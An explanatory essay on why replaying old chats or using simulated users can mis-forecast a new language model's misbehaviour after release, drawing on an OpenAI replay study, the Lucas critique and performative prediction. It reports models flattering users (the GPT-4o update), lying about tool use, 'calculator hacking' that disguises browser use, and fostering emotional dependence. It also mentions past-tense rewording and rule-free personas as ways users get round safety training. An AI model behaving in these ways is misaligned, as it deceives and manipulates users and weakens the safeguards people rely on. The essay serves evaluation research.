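# User adaptation and unanticipated uses as limits on simulated AI deployment

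## What a simulated deployment is and how users can depart from it

A deployment simulation is a test that an AI developer runs before releasing a model. The developer puts the unreleased model (the candidate model) in conditions meant to resemble real use, studies its behavior, and forecasts how it will behave after release. These models are large language models, which exchange messages with people in chat products such as ChatGPT, so a simulation needs messages like the ones people really send. The developer can only get these from the past, either directly from conversations with an earlier model or through artificial users that imitate people. But people change what they ask when a model gets better, and some find uses for it that the developer had not planned.

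### What developers learn from real use

Most tests before a release use prompts (messages to the model) written or chosen for the purpose, such as exam questions, invented scenarios and old conversations that went badly. In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) name three weaknesses of such tests. They cover too few situations, the situations are not typical of what users bring, and models can often tell that they are being tested, which may change their behaviour.

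The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as an evaluation gap, a difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how it performs in the world. In one experiment it cites, researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. The report concludes that some harms surface only in deployment. This may be slightly too strong, since the researchers measured the errors in a study, and a better test could presumably have caught them. In another example, which is closer to real use, models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting.

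In late April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had generally done well in tests on fixed sets of prompts. It had also done well in an A/B test, in which the company gave the new version to a small number of real users and compared their ratings and habits with those of everyone else. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they did not name flattery as the problem, and no test in the release process measured it. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the old version.

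The A/B test also had real users, and they liked the model, so testing with real users is not always enough to find such a fault. The company was counting thumbs up, preferences between two answers and patterns of use, and it could not tell from these whether a reply that pleased someone also did them good. The full release added many more people and staff who were watching the replies for trouble.

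OpenAI has long held that it has to learn in this way. Its *Language model safety and misuse* reports that, over two years in which outside developers had access to models such as GPT-3, misuse often took different forms from those the company had "feared most". *Our approach to AI safety*, which OpenAI published around the time of GPT-4, concedes that even after extensive research and testing the company cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse its technology. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls the practice iterative deployment. The company releases systems one after another and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safe. OpenAI has an obvious reason to favor this argument, since it earns its money from releases, but the *International AI Safety Report* also holds that nobody can design tests for every way a model might fail, because the possible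 uses are too diverse.

When a developer learns about a model's faults from its release, the faults reach users first. For several days in April 2025, the people who showed OpenAI what was wrong with its model were also taking the model's advice. A developer would much rather see the same replies a month earlier, with no real users receiving them. A substitute for public use is also useful because a company may use a new model internally long before the public sees it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before the public saw it.

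### Replay and simulated users

In a replay, the developer takes conversations that people had with an older model and cuts each one off just after a message from the user. The part that is kept, including that message, is called the prefix. The candidate model writes a new answer to each prefix, and the developer counts how often the new answers show some fault, usually with another language model as grader. Williams and colleagues worked mainly with ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data, after software had removed identifying details. For programming work, they used sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding assistant. They also tried WildChat, a public collection of anonymised chats from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to their release and received free access to ChatGPT. Anyone outside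 OpenAI can replay the WildChat conversations.

The other method replaces the person with a simulated user, a language model that a developer instructs or trains to play somebody using another model. In the simplest version, the developer writes a description (a retired teacher, in a hurry, wants to dispute a phone bill, gives up after two bad answers) and lets the simulated user and the candidate model talk until one of them ends the conversation. The developer may base the description on a recorded conversation, summarized as a goal and a manner, on a survey, or on a researcher's imagination. A developer with many recorded conversations can also train the simulated user on the human messages in them, so that it learns to produce the message a person would send next. All of these sources draw on the past, and so does the language model itself, which learned how people write from text older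 than the candidate model.

Replay has the advantage of using messages written by real people, but those messages are fixed, whatever the new model says. A user's third message, for example, was a response to the older model's second answer. If that answer had been better, the user might have asked something else or left satisfied. Williams and colleagues therefore call their single new reply an approximation that may miss how user and model adapt to each other over several turns, although simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early trials. A simulated user can respond to the new model's answers, but a developer has to compare it with real people to find out whether it responds as they would.

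### One user and four changes

Ilse is an invented user who does the paperwork for a furniture workshop. For a year she has used a chat assistant, mostly for letters to customers and suppliers and occasionally for questions about sales tax. Then the developer releases a better model.

Ilse's wording changes first. With the old model, she had learned to add instructions to every request to keep the letter short, not apologise and promise no dates. The new model gets the tone right without them, and after a week she just types that the oak is late again and the customer should know, though she wants the same letter as before.

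Then her choice of tasks changes. The old model made mistakes on tax questions, so she rarely asked it any. The new one does better, and by the end of the month half of her messages are about tax. She had used the assistant for both tasks before, but in different proportions.

A change in user mix can change the average message even if no individual user behaves differently. For example, the workshop's two apprentices might open accounts after hearing about the new model, while several hundred pupils in another town stop asking for help with essays when the school year ends.

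In the autumn the product gains access to its users' mailboxes and bookkeeping software. On the last day of the month, Ilse tells it to match the invoices against the bank statement and write to everyone whose payment is late, and then she goes home. This new use depends on an affordance, something a product lets its users do, such as browsing the web, remembering earlier conversations or acting on files. No one had used the old assistant this way because it could not open a mailbox.

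User adaptation occurs when the same person changes what she asks, or how she asks it, in response to a model. Ilse's shorter messages, her tax questions and her handover of the month's accounts are all examples. If the developer is also changing the model in response to its users, the process is co-adaptation. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 involved some co-adaptation, because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. OpenAI thinks this probably strengthened the flattery.

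A new use can be one that the developer fully expected. For example, whoever connected the assistant to bookkeeping software presumably expected people to use it for bookkeeping. An unanticipated use is one that the developer had not planned or tested for when it released the model. Such a use may have gone on for months in conversations that the company stores but has never sorted by purpose.

### Which changes leave traces in old records

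A large record helps with changes in wording, tasks and user mix because it usually includes people who already behaved that way. A million old conversations will include users as curt as Ilse has become, users who ask about little except tax, and many apprentices. The developer can give these conversations more weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate model makes a serious error in 2 of every 1,000 letters and in 10 of every 1,000 tax answers. If users ask for four letters for every tax question, the forecast is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 serious errors per 1,000 replies. If they ask for equal numbers of each, it is 6. Replaying the old conversations gives the developer the two error rates, but the developer has to guess the new proportions or measure them some other way.

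The traces can also be incomplete. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) limits its experiments to behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages; rarer ones may not show up at all. Williams and colleagues also had to exclude ChatGPT conversations with file attachments for technical reasons, so if Ilse had been attaching her invoices all year, those chats would be missing from the replay. A change in privacy terms can likewise alter which conversations a developer may replay, even if users behave as before. Rewording a familiar request can also change how a model responds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get it past a model's safety training.

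There may be no old conversations to give more weight to for Ilse's new way of doing the month's accounts, because no old prefix contains an assistant with access to a mailbox. At most, the record is likely to include someone who asked the old model to chase up late payers and learned that it could not send mail. If the developer replays that prefix without a mailbox, the candidate model will write a draft or an apology, and the developer will learn nothing about what it does when it can email forty real customers. Simulated users get a little further, since a developer can instruct one to hand over its accounts, but this requires somebody at the company to have already thought of the use. A simulated user that only imitates recorded behaviour has no such instruction to follow.

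Real uses do not always fit neatly under one of these headings. Therapy-like conversation seems to have grown out of ordinary chat, without any new affordance. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people had started to come to ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. To get round a model's rules, some users ask it to play a character who has no such rules. In one sense, these personas only reword requests that the model had already refused. Delegated computer work is closest to Ilse's month-end, since users now ask models to edit files, call tools and send network requests, and a single job can take hundreds of these steps, as Williams and colleagues describe.

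To test whether a simulation built from past behaviour can forecast these changes, a developer can repeat the same measurements after release and compare them with the forecast, as Williams and colleagues did for several OpenAI models. This comparison only tests the forecast against the changes that users happened to make in that period. If most users kept asking the assistant to write letters, a good result is weak evidence that the forecast will hold once the assistant gains access to their mailboxes. Williams and colleagues similarly caution that their results are not evidence that the method would hold up under a step-change in affordances.

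## Working out how much of a forecast depends on user behaviour

A replay forecast averages the candidate model's failure rates across situations, weighting each rate by how common that situation was in the old records. After release, user behaviour determines how common each situation is.

### The error formula

Let h stand for a context, meaning the conversation so far together with the tools and files the model can use. Let f(h) be the candidate model's failure rate in that context, and D_old(h) the share of recorded use that falls there. To get the forecast r̂, the developer multiplies the two for every context and adds up the results:

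r̂ = Σ D_old(h) · f(h)

The true rate r after release is the same sum with D_new(h), the share of use that falls in each context once people have the new model:

r = Σ D_new(h) · f(h)

The difference between r and r̂ is the prefix-distribution error, the part of the forecast's error that comes from users' requests differing from the recorded ones. The formulas assume that the developer has measured f(h) correctly. If the tools, settings or software in the test differ from the real product, the forecast also has an environment error. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its predecessor and again, after release, on prefixes from its own users. The model and the test software were the same both times, so a difference between the two replays has to come from the prefixes. (In their data, most of the largest errors came from the environment.)

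Some new use may fall in contexts that are absent from the records. Let m be the share of use after release that does so, and ν (the Greek letter nu) the candidate model's failure rate there. Let r′ be its failure rate after release in the familiar contexts, which can differ from r̂ because people may combine familiar requests in new proportions. The true rate is then (1 − m)r′ + mν, and subtracting the forecast gives the error:

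r − r̂ = (1 − m)(r′ − r̂) + m(ν − r̂)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the replay forecasts 20 failures per 100,000 replies. After release, the rate in familiar contexts is 25 per 100,000, but one percent of replies come from new uses, where the rate is 2,000 per 100,000. The overall rate is then 0.99 × 25 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 44.75 per 100,000, more than twice the forecast. New uses account for about 20 of the 25 extra failures, despite their small share of replies, and familiar uses account for about 5.

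The table shows what happens to the same forecast of 20 under other assumptions. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| New use (m) | Familiar rate (r′) | New-use rate (ν) | Error from familiar use | Error from new use | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | none | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| 1% | 25 | 2,000 | 4.95 | 19.8 | 44.75 |
| 10% | 20 | 200 | 0 | 18 | 38 |
| 1% | 15 | 500 | −4.95 | 4.8 | 19.85 |

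In the last row, the forecast looks almost perfect only because the familiar contexts became safer while a new use added failures. A developer who compares only the totals after release would conclude that users had not changed much. Williams and colleagues note that prefix and environment errors can offset each other in the same way.

### Why a larger replay does not help with new uses

Replaying more conversations makes r̂ more precise, but the forecast still omits m and ν because neither appears in the replay. With a million replies and a failure rate of 20 per 100,000, the developer counts about 200 failures, and chance alone could move the forecast to anything between roughly 17 and 23 per 100,000. With a hundred million replies, the range narrows to between 19.7 and 20.3, but the true rate in the example is still 44.75.

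Williams and colleagues say coverage depends largely on sample size, with spotting the failures in the sample as a separate problem. They expect nearly full coverage as the data grow without limit, which is right for any context that occasionally appears in the old traffic. For very rare failures, they suggest oversampling riskier conversations and then correcting for the bias, but this also requires the context to be somewhere in the records. They acknowledge that neither a larger sample nor oversampling would be enough if new affordances bring risks that old prefixes do not elicit, and they ask readers to treat their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled.

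### Reweighting and overlap

The error from familiar use is easier to correct. If the developer can estimate the new proportions, it can correct the forecast without new conversations by giving each replayed conversation the weight D_new(h) / D_old(h). In the earlier example, where users go from four letters per tax question to equal numbers of each, a letter gets the weight 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and a tax question gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5.

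The weight is undefined where D_old(h) is zero and unmanageably large where D_old(h) is tiny. Suppose that three conversations in a sample of a million resemble a use that will soon make up 1% of conversations. Each of the three gets a weight of about 3,300. If the candidate model fails in none of them, this use adds nothing to the forecast; if it fails in one, the use adds 333 failures per 100,000 replies. The developer could generate a thousand replies to each prefix, but they would still cover only three situations.

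In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) addressed this problem for advertisements on Microsoft's Bing search engine. (Williams and colleagues cite their work as a precedent for replay.) They discard observations whose weights exceed a ceiling, then report two kinds of uncertainty. The outer interval shows how far chance could have moved the estimate, and it shrinks with more data of the same kind. The inner interval shows how far the estimate could be off because the data barely cover some situations. If the inner interval is wide, the developer should change how it collects data.

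A similar calculation for the invented example shows that a replay leaves a wide range of possible failure rates. If 1% of use is in unrecorded contexts, the failure rate in those contexts could be anywhere from zero to 100,000 per 100,000. With a rate of 25 per 100,000 in familiar contexts, the overall rate could therefore be anywhere from about 25 to about 1,025 per 100,000. Only evidence about the new use can narrow this range.

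Bottou and colleagues also tested their method on live traffic. An ad had to reach a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear in the prominent position above the search results. For five weeks they multiplied the reserves on each page by a random number, mostly between about 0.5 and 1.75, and recorded 22 million pages. They reweighted these pages to estimate how many ads and clicks, and how much revenue, other reserves would have produced. They also actually lowered the reserves by about 18% for a separate group of pages, and the results closely matched the estimates. The inner intervals widened sharply for reserves outside the range that the random numbers had explored.

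This is good evidence for reweighting, but the conditions were much more favourable than those of a model release. The researchers had chosen the random numbers themselves, so they could calculate every weight, whereas nobody knows D_new before a release. They also asked what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", and they randomised single page views regardless of who was looking, so no user was assigned to one setting long enough to get used to it. Their isolation assumption is that the outcome on one page does not affect the others. They acknowledge its limits, since people who see too many irrelevant ads learn to ignore them, and such effects add up over weeks.

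Bottou and colleagues also explain that replay is valid only if the developer knows every causal step between the part it changes and the result it measures. In a chat, the developer knows how a prefix leads to the candidate model's reply and how the reply leads to the grader's verdict, since software carries out both steps. But a person writes the next message, and the developer doesn't fully know how the reply affects what they write. As Bottou and colleagues remark of their own equations, "whoever designed the user did not leave sufficient documentation."

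### The Lucas critique

A developer could try to guess the new proportions from earlier releases. If tax questions rose by a tenth after the last improvement, perhaps they will again. Economists once forecast the effects of government policy in a similar way. The best-known objection to this method is the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas set out in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976).

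The economic models of the time used equations, fitted to past data, to describe how households and companies respond to incomes, prices and taxes. To simulate a policy, an economist changed the tax rate in the equations and kept everything else the same. Lucas argued that this is a mistake because the equations summarise decisions people made with the old policy in mind. Under a new policy, people will expect different things and decide differently, so the equations will change too.

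One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Earlier economists had estimated its effect by assuming companies would expect any credit to be permanent. But a company that expects the credit to lapse next year has a reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that if a credit is typically off for five years and then on for one, switching it on would stimulate investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. In an extreme case, the ratio was about 7. These figures come from a simple theoretical model in which companies adjust within a year, and he expected slower adjustment to reduce them somewhat.

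Another example is the Phillips curve, which showed that higher inflation had gone with lower unemployment in past data. Governments seemed able to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. In Lucas's model, producers who see their own prices rise cannot tell at once whether demand for their goods has grown or all prices are going up, so they produce more, partly by mistake. As long as average inflation stays the same, an economist will find a stable link between inflation and output. If the government permanently raises inflation to exploit the link, producers come to expect it and the extra output disappears.

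Lucas accepted that the models forecast well from one quarter to the next. They did so because forecasters kept refitting the equations and habits usually change slowly. He denied that this success was evidence about what would happen under a different policy, and he pointed out that some policies change behaviour immediately. For example, when people know that a tax surcharge is temporary, they spend a larger share of their remaining income.

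For a replay, the release of a new model is the change of policy. The critique affects D_old but not f(h), which is a fact about the candidate model. For example, Ilse's share of tax questions was low because the old model made mistakes, and there is no reason to expect it to stay low with a better one. Still, Lucas's argument shows only that the error can be large. Its size for a given release has to be measured, and many updates may change people's habits very little.

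### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) mathematically analyse models whose deployment changes the data they are used to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default will charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper, θ stands for a model's parameters (the numbers set by training) and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying that model.

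They then distinguish a model's average loss on the data it brings about itself, which they call performative risk, from its average loss on data that another model brought about. If each failure counts as a loss of 1, a replay measures the candidate model's loss on D(θ_old), the data the old model brought about. But the developer wants to know the candidate's performative risk, which is its loss on D(θ_new).

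How far apart these can be depends on how strongly the data respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues call D ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the two sets of parameters. W is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability has to move and how far. In words, similar models lead to similar data. If the candidate model's failure rate also changes by at most L per unit of distance between contexts, the replay's prefix-distribution error is at most L · ε · ‖θ_new − θ_old‖. A developer who knew L, ε and the distance between the old and new parameters could therefore guarantee a limit on this error.

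Most of the theory is about what happens when a developer repeatedly retrains a model on data that the previous version produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on its own data produces the same model. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts the toss of a biased coin, and the prediction slightly shifts the coin's odds. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best fit to the data is 0.2 plus a tenth of the parameter last deployed. Starting from 0, retraining gives 0.2, then 0.22, then 0.222, and settles at about 0.2222. A parameter of 0.25 would have a lower loss on its own data than this stable model has on its own, because a more confident prediction makes the coin more predictable.

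Retraining is certain to settle like this if ε < γ/β and the loss meets two conditions. Its curvature must be at least γ everywhere, and β must limit how quickly its slope changes when the parameters or the data change. A higher γ means that the data determine the best parameters more firmly. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is one half, the distance at least halves every time. If it is 1 or more, retraining can go back and forth forever.

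*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, covers later extensions of these results to several competing developers, to influence between users, and to generative models that train on their own output. The convergence results it reviews all assume that the data shift in a sufficiently regular way. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) relates such results to retraining language models and still gives low sensitivity relative to the curvature of the loss as the standard condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a learner will reach stability if its average shortfall against the best fixed model shrinks towards zero. But that learner receives fresh data after each deployment, so the result does not help a developer who needs a forecast before the first deployment.

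A wholly new use is hard to fit into this picture because people often take it up only once the model passes a threshold. Perdomo and colleagues give a small example in which the model is a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if that number is below one half and 0 otherwise. Models at 0.499 and 0.5 are almost identical but produce opposite outcomes, so no value of ε is large enough. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 and never settles. Similarly, Ilse will not hand over the month's accounts to an assistant that gets every third invoice wrong, but at some level of accuracy she will hand over all of them. If many users have nearly the same threshold, a small improvement in the model produces a large new use. The definition rules out only sudden new uses, since it allows one that grows gradually as models improve.

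Access to a mailbox also breaks another of the theory's assumptions, that the data depend only on the model, so deploying the same model twice must give the same data. A developer that connects an unchanged model to its users' mailboxes changes the data without changing θ. The developer could add the connection as a parameter, but a connection is either on or off, so this produces another jump. For language models, ε is also difficult to estimate because nobody can subtract the parameters of one model from those of a model of a different size.

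### Predicting responses from people's goals

One response is to model what people want instead of what they have done. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, contrasts performative prediction, which assumes that people's responses are smooth, with the other approaches it covers, which start from people's utility functions, or how much they value each outcome. Economists call this kind of model structural. If people's goals stay the same when their options change, a structural model can predict how they will respond to an option they have never had.

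Lucas himself proposed that economists estimate how behaviour depends on the rule behind a policy, and he used household spending as an example. Suppose people spend a fixed share of the income they expect over the long run. An equation fitted to past incomes will treat a permanent raise as partly temporary and predict too small a rise in spending at first. An economist who starts from the households' goal can predict the full rise immediately, even if no government has ever tried the policy.

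In machine learning, the same idea appears in strategic classification, the study of people who change their details to get a better decision from a model. Perdomo and colleagues construct D(θ) by assuming that each person makes the change with the greatest benefit minus cost. In their simulation, loan applicants change details such as their number of open credit lines to lower their predicted risk. The applicants' original details come from a real dataset, but the researchers assumed the benefits and costs, so the simulation does not test whether real applicants respond this way.

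Here is a rough structural model of Ilse, again with invented numbers. Doing the month's accounts by hand takes her 240 minutes. Instructing the assistant takes 20 and checking its work takes 60, so she saves 160 minutes if nothing goes wrong. A serious mistake takes her 600 minutes to repair. She therefore gains from handing over the accounts if 600 times the chance of a mistake is less than 160, which means a chance below about 27%. If the old model made a serious mistake in 40% of months and the candidate model does so in 10%, the developer should expect her to switch. Using a range of such times for different users, the developer can estimate how many people will do the same. The estimate can include a jump in use that extrapolating from Ilse's old messages would not have shown.

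The calculation covers only options the developer thought of, in this case doing the accounts by hand or handing them over. It can't be used to discover a third thing that Ilse might do with a mailbox. It also works only if she knows roughly how reliable the new model is. Lucas held that outsiders can predict people's responses only when both groups share a view of what is changing, which is most plausible for fixed rules that everyone has discussed and understood. He thought the novelty of the American investment tax credit of 1962 made it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to work out what companies had expected of it. Users are in a similar position in the first weeks after a release. Some will trust the model with their accounts too early, and others will not hear about the feature for months.

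The forecaster also has to estimate or assume users' goals and costs, which may change too. Ilse might stop checking the accounts after three good months, which saves her an hour but makes mistakes more expensive. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, discusses an objection by the economists Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Lucas's critique also applies to his own strategy. Grossman's remedy is to model the policymakers' choices as well. An AI developer is in the policymaker's position, since it decides what to release next partly by looking at what its users do.

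Even a rough structural model can supply plausible values for m, the new use's share of the total, which a replay cannot. To estimate ν, the failure rate in the new use, the developer also has to build a test in which the candidate model has a mailbox and some accounts to settle. Suppose the test gives 2,000 failures per 100,000 replies and the structural model puts m between 0.1% and 3%. If the failure rate in familiar uses is 25 per 100,000, the formula gives about 27 to 84 failures per 100,000 replies, compared with the replay's forecast of 20.

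## Checking a replay forecast against what users later did

The main published check of a replay forecast so far is the OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues, who forecast how often several ChatGPT models would misbehave and then counted how often they did.

### The forecasts

The study covers the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. It uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the others. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content that OpenAI does not allow, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

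GPT-5 Thinking graded both the replayed and the real replies, using the same instructions. The comparison therefore tests whether a replay predicts what the grader will find in real replies. If the grader misses some kind of lie in both sets, the forecast can still look accurate.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered a first set of forecasts in early March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered the main forecasts on 20 April, when the model had been public for about six weeks. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. After seeing them, the team corrected two mistakes that had made the replay look better than it was.

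### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two simpler methods. One assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The other uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a standard test built from real conversations in which earlier models went wrong. This test covers only nine of the 20 categories.

The replay did best at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. In the categories both tests cover, a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay got the direction right in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model had passed every prompt, so the test predicted no change. For the 14 smaller changes, the replay was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times.

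Reports often give the 12-out-of-13 figure without these details. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the figure as 92 percent without saying that it applies only to large changes. In a forum summary, Williams and colleagues themselves attribute the result to their GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 cases come from that release.

The forecasts of exact rates are harder to judge. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be 15 or about 6.7. But reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 also gives a median error of about a factor of 1.5, based on GPT-5.4's published rates.

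The study's registered test gave a similar result. It scores each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true. The replay scored better than the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Many rates barely changed between the two models, which made a forecast of no change hard to beat. The replay came closer than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9.

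The forecasts from before the release did no better overall, again coming out ahead in 11 of 20 categories. For harassment, the rate in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, works out to 46.6 per 100,000 replies. The revised forecast, from a more realistic replay, was 36.5, which was further from the real rate of 63.4.

The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

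| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

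The first row shows why a developer might still want a replay. Lies about tools tripled, and the replay predicted the increase almost exactly, whereas a forecast that reuses old rates can't predict any change.

The largest error is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for something. The replay predicted that this would nearly vanish, but it tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method. They attribute this one mainly to differences between the test environment and the real product.

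Calculator hacking is also the study's one example of a new misbehaviour that a replay could have revealed. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later found it by running an automated audit on GPT-5.1's replies to old GPT-5 conversations, so they could have known about it before the release. A replay is well suited to catching this kind of surprise, in which a new model responds in a new way to familiar requests.

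Some of the forecast error seems to be a steady bias that affects the old model's replay as well as the new one's. A developer can try to remove it by replaying both models on the same prefixes, dividing the new model's replay rate by the old model's, and multiplying the old model's real rate by the result. For hate, the replays gave 14.3 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4. Applying that ratio to GPT-5.2's real rate gives a forecast of about 31, which is closer than 25.1 to the real rate of 39.0. The harassment forecast would also improve, from 36.5 to about 54, but the correction would have made the forecasts for sexual content and non-violent crime worse.

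### Separating changed requests from a flawed test

To find out how much of the error came from the prefixes, Williams and colleagues compared three rates for each kind of misbehaviour:

1. GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations in the test environment. This gives the forecast.
2. After the release, GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from its own users' conversations, again in the test environment.
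3. The grader counts the misbehaviour in the replies that GPT-5.4 actually gave its users.

The factor between the first two rates is the prefix-distribution error. The factor between the second and third is the environment error, because both rates come from the same model and the same users' conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three rates are 10, 20 and 16. The old prefixes made the forecast too low by a factor of 2, and the environment made the second rate too high by a factor of 1.25. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.6 overall.

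With a perfect test environment, the forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category. OpenAI calls this "good news" because it expects a test environment to be easier to improve than a forecast of what users will ask. The researchers suspect that the main fault was generating the replayed replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed it.

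This reasoning seems right, because engineers can compare two pieces of software line by line but can't look up next month's requests. Still, a 2.5-fold error is large for some decisions. If the forecast is 20 per 100,000, the real rate could be anywhere from 8 to 50, and the developer does not know before a release which categories will have the largest errors.

The prefix-distribution error also includes effects other than user adaptation. A prefix contains the assistant's earlier replies as well as the user's messages, so in a long conversation from the old records, GPT-5.4 continues from GPT-5.2's answers and may behave differently than it would after its own. The error also includes seasonal effects, since the study's GPT-5.2 conversations run from 11 December to 31 January, across the Christmas holidays, and its GPT-5.4 conversations run from 12 to 26 March. Because OpenAI removed the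 details that link conversations to accounts, the comparison cannot show whether people changed their habits or the mix of users changed.

Earlier releases may have involved shifts larger than 2.5 times. For GPT-5.2's help with violent crime, Williams and colleagues list a forecast of 6.2 per 100,000 from GPT-5.1's conversations and a second replay rate of 26.2, which appears to come from GPT-5.2's own conversations. The real rate was 24.9. If the second rate does come from GPT-5.2's conversations, almost all of the forecast's fourfold error came from the prefixes rather than the environment.

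The forecast got the direction wrong for one of the 13 large changes, a rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2, and this case shows the same pattern. The forecast was 37.8, the second replay gave 100.3, and the real rate was 88.7. But the team may have changed its replay software between the two runs, which could also explain the difference.

Williams and colleagues also found that rates in a typical category varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Users cannot have caused all of the weekly variation, since OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions.

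The researchers conclude that they should probably have taken their prefixes from the most recent weeks instead of a longer period. Newer prefixes would help the forecast account for seasonal changes and news events, but they would help less with changes the release itself causes, because even the newest prefixes come from conversations with the old model.

### Emotional reliance

One of the larger misses was in emotional reliance, where a change in users would be a natural explanation. This category covers replies that encourage harmful dependence on the assistant, exclusive attachment to it, or manipulation in the relationship. GPT-5.2 gave 12.6 such replies per 100,000. The replay predicted a slight fall to 10.6 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 32.1, about three times the forecast.

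Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the team replayed around 200,000 prefixes, a rate of 10.6 per 100,000 means about 21 flagged replies, and the underlying rate would be between 6 and 15 per 100,000 after allowing for sampling error.

The published text does not establish whether users caused the gap. People may have brought GPT-5.4 more of their personal troubles, or stayed longer in conversations about them, but the model may also have behaved differently in the real product than in the test. The error split sets a rough limit on the users' part. If changed prefixes caused at most a 2.5-fold error in any category, the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 1.2 to a 3-fold error. The prefixes could account for most of the remaining error or none of it.

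Even a large prefix-distribution error here would not show whether different users had arrived or the model had changed how the same users behaved. For example, if GPT-5.4 was a little warmer than GPT-5.2 in its first few replies, users might have responded by confiding in it. The later prefixes would then look very different, even though the same people had arrived with the same troubles. Replaying a single reply to an old prefix cannot reproduce that process.

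Another OpenAI test also missed the rise. In this test, deliberately difficult simulated users hold long conversations with the company's models on sensitive subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, for emotional reliance, 95.3% of GPT-5.2's replies and 98.5% of GPT-5.4's comply with the company's policies. GPT-5.4 looked better than GPT-5.2 with simulated users and slightly better with old prefixes, but it did worse with real users.

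A change in real conversations that neither test captured could explain this pattern. So could something in the real product, such as a setting that both tests lacked, that made the model behave worse. OpenAI warns that error rates in its simulated conversations do not represent ordinary use, so the two sets of results may not rise and fall together.

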